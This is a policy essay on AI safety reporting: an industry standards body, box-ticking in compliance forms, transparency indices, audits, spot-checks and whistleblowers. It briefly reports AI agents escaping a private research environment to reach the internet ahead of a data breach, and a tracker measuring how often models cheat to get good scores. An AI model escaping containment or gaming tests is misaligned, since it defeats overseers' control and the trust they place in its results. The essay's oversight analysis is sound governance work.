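The federal government has the widest reach within the United States but no settled procedure. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. Some people in the industry think it lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

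Federal officials can act forcefully without a common standard. In June 2026 the commerce secretary placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, as TechCentral recounts. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that the company said followed no rules or protocol. A published schema could have given both sides agreed facts to argue from, though the government would still have had the power to impose the controls.

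### The industry's proposed standards authority

Soon after that dispute, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the government and funded by the AI companies. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. A majority of its board would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a legal condition of selling in the United States. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, more like the aviation regulator.

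Neither has happened. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration (The Next Web, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, 2026). The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

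SAFA's planned work overlaps heavily with that of a technical regulator. Li Jia's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and a system for certifying auditors. SAFA would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety commitments. In September the planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, how it would divide the work with CAISI, who could join, or what enforcement powers it would have.

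One argument for such a body is that the companies run the tests, hold the logs and know which figures their systems can produce, so their staff could quickly spot an unworkable definition. SAFA could also revise a field without waiting for a legislature, and its members could apply the same definition in every country where they operate. The US government may not offer an alternative for some time. Li reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

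However, the companies would be defining the measures by which the public judges them. They have an interest in a narrow definition of an incident, and one that left out training and testing would have excluded the Hugging Face breach. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international financial standards worked because breaking them carried real penalties. TechCentral quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance means "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

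Coverage is a problem too. Li reports that the first round of assessments will probably not include Meta or many developers of open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who would have little say in its standards.

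The comparison with FINRA weakens the case for SAFA in its present form. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and most of its rule changes need the SEC's approval. These two requirements stop FINRA's members from choosing rules that suit them. SAFA would also give the industry a role in writing rules, but without compulsory membership or a public supervisor.

A better arrangement would let SAFA draft and pilot fields while a public regulator decides whether to adopt them. The regulator would publish its reasons for changing a draft, and could write a field itself if the companies failed to propose one. Australia is considering a similar division between technical work and enforcement. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), its government announced in November that a new regulator would enforce compulsory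 protections for frontier AI, with the Australian AI Safety Institute supplying technical expertise. The announcement did not include draft legislation.

DIGIT could try this arrangement on a small scale without waiting for SAFA or Congress. From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will have to decide whether each change makes a model "substantially modified". The office could ask several of them to pilot a common definition during the first year.

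## Why reporting becomes box-ticking, and what prevents it

Even if New York's pilot succeeds and every developer fills in the same fields in the same way by 2028, the reports could still be useless. Staff might complete them accurately and on time without anyone at the company or the regulator learning anything or acting differently because of them. This checklist theatre doesn't require bad faith, and it has several causes that need different remedies.

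### How a form loses its meaning

The best-known cause of box-ticking is that people change their behaviour once others judge them by a number. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the wording people now quote, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a regulator publishes the share of high-risk changes that each developer retested before release, and one developer retested eight out of ten, or 80%. If it reclassifies the other two as medium-risk, its share rises to 100%, but its customers are no safer.

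Reporting also becomes box-ticking when companies copy their earlier reports. Wording that a regulator accepted last year is the safest to submit this year, so it tends to survive after the facts have changed. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that most American companies' financial filings closely resembled their previous ones. When a company changed its wording, its shares hardly moved on the day of the filing but tended to do worse over the following months, which suggests that few investors had compared the two versions.

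In a quiet quarter, a developer may have nothing new to report and can reasonably repeat its earlier answers. But readers can't tell whether someone checked a repeated answer last week or nobody has looked at it for two years. A schema could therefore require the date of the last check beside every unchanged answer.

Templates don't prevent box-ticking, because people can fill in the easy parts and neglect the rest. In *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, tairc cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. The evaluation and limitations sections were among those most often left incomplete. Most of these cards came from small developers with no duty to report, so the result may not apply to frontier companies.

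The people who fill in a form may also have no say in the decisions it describes. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the formal procedures that outsiders expect and keep them separate from their daily work. At an AI company, a compliance team could write a careful account of the risks, and a product manager could set the release date without reading it.

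Sometimes nobody outside the company reads the report either. A company that gets no questions about its reports for two years will put less care into the next one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that its enforcement depends on the press, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

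Finally, readers may take a complete form as evidence of a safe system. The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life. When auditors could not directly inspect complicated work, they checked the organisation's control systems instead, and organisations rearranged their work to produce the records auditors wanted. Power argued that the audits reassured outsiders, although few people tested whether they improved anything. In AI, an inspector might confirm that developer B has a signed procedure for rolling back a release but never find out whether the procedure works.

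### A checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgery offers the best evidence on what happens when a form that seems to work becomes compulsory. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist meant to help surgical teams communicate better and work more consistently. The trial covered eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Thousands of hospitals adopted it or took an interest.

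Then, in July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly the share of their operations in which staff had used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other beginning three months after. Together the periods covered more than 215,000 operations.

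| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have reduced deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes anything close to the halving in the first study. If the measured difference was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

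One explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the checklist without using it properly. Almost all of the province's 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in early 2013. Each hospital supplied its own figure, and typically a coordinator, often a nurse, judged whether the team had completed the list. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

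Results from elsewhere support this explanation. Urbach and colleagues note that the only later studies to match the original gains included team training or a wider safety system. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid introduction of the checklist, with little organised support, with a sustained programme in South Carolina that cut deaths by 22%. Yet 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals told the researchers they had used a special intervention or educational programme. Many of these programmes may have been slight, in which case the "yes" answers were as uninformative as the compliance figures.

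Other explanations don't involve box-ticking. Ontario's hospitals started with less than half the death rate of the original eight, so they had less room to improve, and some may already have been doing much of what the checklist required. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent effects that seemed larger in developing countries, but it describes the possible reasons as largely speculative. Both main studies compared hospitals with their own earlier results, so an unrelated trend could have exaggerated the effect in one or hidden it in the other. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than late adopters, which is weak evidence against the idea that enthusiasm made the difference.

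These explanations are hard to separate, but Ontario's experience shows a weakness in the compliance figure. Once nearly every hospital reported 99% or 100%, nobody could use the figure to tell a team that discussed each item from one that ticked the list afterwards. A field for whether an AI developer had "completed its safety review" would probably have the same weakness. Fields for how long the developer takes to halt a system, or how well it detects staged incidents, would be harder to satisfy with a tick.

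### The Transparency Index and its fall from 58 to 40

Researchers and campaigners have scored AI companies' documents for several years. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a group of American universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

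The rise in 2024 partly reflected a change of method. The researchers scored only public information in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Those companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This suggests that even a voluntary common form can lead companies to publish information they otherwise would not have.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced most of the form. 55 indicators were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. They also made some indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for useless answers. Under the old rules, a company could get credit for stating that a language model was capable of "text generation". The new indicator requires a list of the abilities the company specifically trained the model to have.

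The set of companies also changed. Only seven of the 13 companies in 2025 submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Six companies that the researchers scored in both years fell by an average of 15.5 points, ranging from two points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, so newcomers don't explain the whole decline. But nobody can say how much the stricter questions contributed to those falls, because the researchers did not publish a 2025 score under the old indicators. Some of the decline was certainly real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

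The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, and the average rose by almost ten points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Some of the increase came from greater transparency, but some may have come from companies filling in the form better.

### Scores for safety frameworks and safety practices

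*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises companies make in 12 safety frameworks. Each framework was rated from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

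The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so 18% doesn't mean the typical company does 18% of what safety requires. The scores are more useful for finding gaps. Stelling and colleagues marked down the many frameworks that used phrases such as "may consider" at the points where a company would have to pause development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These scores suggest that the people who write a framework may have little power over the decisions in it, although a company could have such an officer and not mention it.

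The third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers practice more widely. Published in July, it assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the evidence, which came from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, so it can track changes better than the Transparency Index, but its experts choose their own weights within each domain.

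Patient outsiders can therefore find missing answers, vague promises and commitments that a company has quietly weakened. They can also embarrass a company that says it can't publish something by pointing to a competitor that already has. But they can't tell whether the answers are true. The Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and Stelling and colleagues make much the same point about frameworks. A company with impressive documents that nobody follows would score better than one with good habits and thin documents.

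OpenAI's record in mid-2026 shows how large this blind spot can be. The Institute's experts ranked the company first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. On 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment had reached the internet through the package service, a step towards the Hugging Face breach in July. The experts could not have known this because OpenAI had not disclosed it. They did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use began rather than afterwards, so readers would have learned more from their comments than from the grade.

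Scorers also disagree about the same company. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, whereas AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave it 5%. Both gave Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, while other raters also count research and model cards. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but readers should still allow for this.

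Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies write about them. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate of cheating to get a good score ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company can't improve its rate by writing a better report, but it can train its models for the test. The tracker covers models that outsiders can use, so it would not have caught agents that escaped from a private research environment.

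### Independent audits and their missing standards

An auditor with access to a company's records can check claims that outside scorers have to take on trust. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are therefore the most direct remedy for unchecked reports. They should also discourage companies from copying the previous year's answers, since an auditor who returns each year can ask what staff did to confirm an unchanged answer.

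Industry groups opposed the requirement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

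Didech's reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because two capable firms can still reach different verdicts if they have no common standard. The objection is strongest when an auditor must judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, and much weaker when the auditor must check whether outside testers had access for 21 business days or whether a rehearsal took place on 3 June. A schema of defined fields would supply many of the standards that TechNet found missing, and the audit could start with those fields while researchers worked on the rest.

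The best evidence on audits comes from pollution control. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and three co-authors described an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, whose readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, remeasured some of their readings and later gave bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

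The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of a safety culture. Still, the experiment's results are a cause for concern in Illinois, where the rules on auditors' independence let developers hire their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them out of fees it collects from developers.

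Even an honest audit may confirm that a company followed its own framework without showing that its releases are safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped to shape the Illinois law, said in an article carried by the news station WTOP that auditors will check whether a company followed its framework, but that a company might do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. This is Power's point about checking control systems instead of the work. Requiring auditors to test a few results themselves, for example by ordering an unannounced halt, would partly address the problem.

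The same article describes New York's law as requiring only a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. One audit could show that a company has a system for collecting its figures, but not that staff still use it three years later. The new office's power to make rules is more promising, though there is no evidence yet of how the office will use it.

Some evaluators may soon work inside the companies for longer periods. OpenAI says it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Someone who attends the meetings where managers decide on a release could see whether they use the safety report, whereas an auditor who arrives afterwards would have to infer this from minutes and emails.

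### Reading the reports and checking a few answers

A regulator can also check individual answers itself, without waiting for a yearly audit. Suppose a schema has 60 fields, and each quarter an inspector picks three at random and asks a developer for the underlying records. If one field is false all year, the inspector has about a 19% chance of picking it at least once. If six are false, the chance of picking at least one of them rises to 72%. Because random picks will probably miss a single false field, the inspector should also pick some fields deliberately, as with the sampling of routine changes, starting with sudden improvements and figures that barely meet a threshold.

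The best evidence for checks of this kind is the Gujarat experiment, which included them. Their effect depends on developers not being able to predict what will be checked. If developers knew that inspectors always checked the incident count, they would prepare that count carefully and neglect the rest of the report.

Software can help with reading reports. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the disclosures of the six companies that submitted no report. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything. A regulator could use such an agent to compare each report with the previous one and list every sentence that had not changed. Someone would still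 have to question the company, because staff have more reason to take care when they expect questions.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

All three state laws forbid misleading statements. Penalties for them address deliberate falsehood and give executives a reason to find out what their staff are filing. In Illinois, they can reach $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, according to WTOP. For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. With a 19% chance of detection, a $1 million fine would average about $190,000 per false field, so bad publicity would probably deter a company more.

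Penalties can also make reports less informative, because a company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep the framework vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 doesn't set a minimum for what a company must promise in its framework. Companies would have less room to be vague if the penalties were for false answers in defined fields.

Requiring a signature could help connect the safety report to the release decision. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally. A schema could similarly require the executive who approved a model's release to sign its report and state which findings affected the decision. The executive might sign without reading the report, but could not later claim that someone else was responsible for it.

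Employees often know that a report is misleading long before an inspector does. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Protecting whistleblowers therefore addresses two causes of box-ticking, because it lets staff who fill in forms but don't make decisions raise concerns, and it provides a check on things nobody else examines.

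SB 53 includes protections for whistleblowers, but a company's whistleblowing policy can become a box-ticking exercise like any other form. The Future of Life Institute's experts judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say. A schema could include the number of internal safety concerns staff raised and the share resolved within 90 days. The number may be low because there was little to report or because staff were afraid, so an auditor should interview some of them in private.

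### Comparing past claims with later incidents

A complete report is less reassuring if last year's turned out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out, so anyone who read only that version would not have noticed a problem.

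A regulator could make such comparisons routine. After each incident, an official would look up the developer's most recent report on the system version involved and record what the developer had written there about the weakness. The table shows this comparison for the incidents that the two invented developers reported in one year.

| What the last report said about the weakness | Developer A (invented) | Developer B (invented) |
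|---|---|---|
| Named it as an open risk | 8 | 0 |
| Did not mention it | 3 | 1 |
| Stated that controls would prevent it | 1 | 3 |
| Total incidents | 12 | 4 |

B had fewer incidents, but three of the four contradicted its own report, so its other assurances deserve less trust. Four incidents are too few to justify much more than closer inspection. Comparing incidents with reports discourages copied text as well as false reassurance, because a company that has to answer for an old statement has a reason to reread it.

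Developers could defend themselves by listing every conceivable danger, as many publicly traded companies do in the risk sections of their annual reports. To prevent this, the schema could limit each developer to ranking the five weaknesses it considers most likely to cause an incident in the coming year. Officials would also need to guard against hindsight by recording when a report was reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

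There is little direct evidence that back-checking makes later reports more honest. Back-checking also depends on incidents, so it can't be used to check a developer that has had none or has detected none. But it requires very little new information if the regulator keeps every version of every report.

### Dropping fields that no longer distinguish developers

A field that everyone answers the same way takes up staff time and makes the report look more informative than it is. Ontario's compliance figure had become such a field by 2013. Removing these fields at the yearly revision would help against targets that companies have learned to meet, and would leave readers less to skim. The evidence for removing them is indirect, mainly from the Transparency Index, where companies had earned credit on old indicators for uninformative answers.

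A field can still be useful when every developer gives the same answer. If they all report that they retested every high-risk change before release, the rule may be working, and dropping the field could remove their reason to retest. Before dropping the field, the regulator should check the records at several companies. If the answers match the records, it could keep the field but collect it less often. If one company ran a full set of tests and another ran a single quick one, the field needs a stricter definition.

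Some fields should stay even if the answer rarely changes. Every developer may report for ten years that nobody has stolen its model weights, but the field would still be worth having because a developer whose weights were stolen would have to report it.
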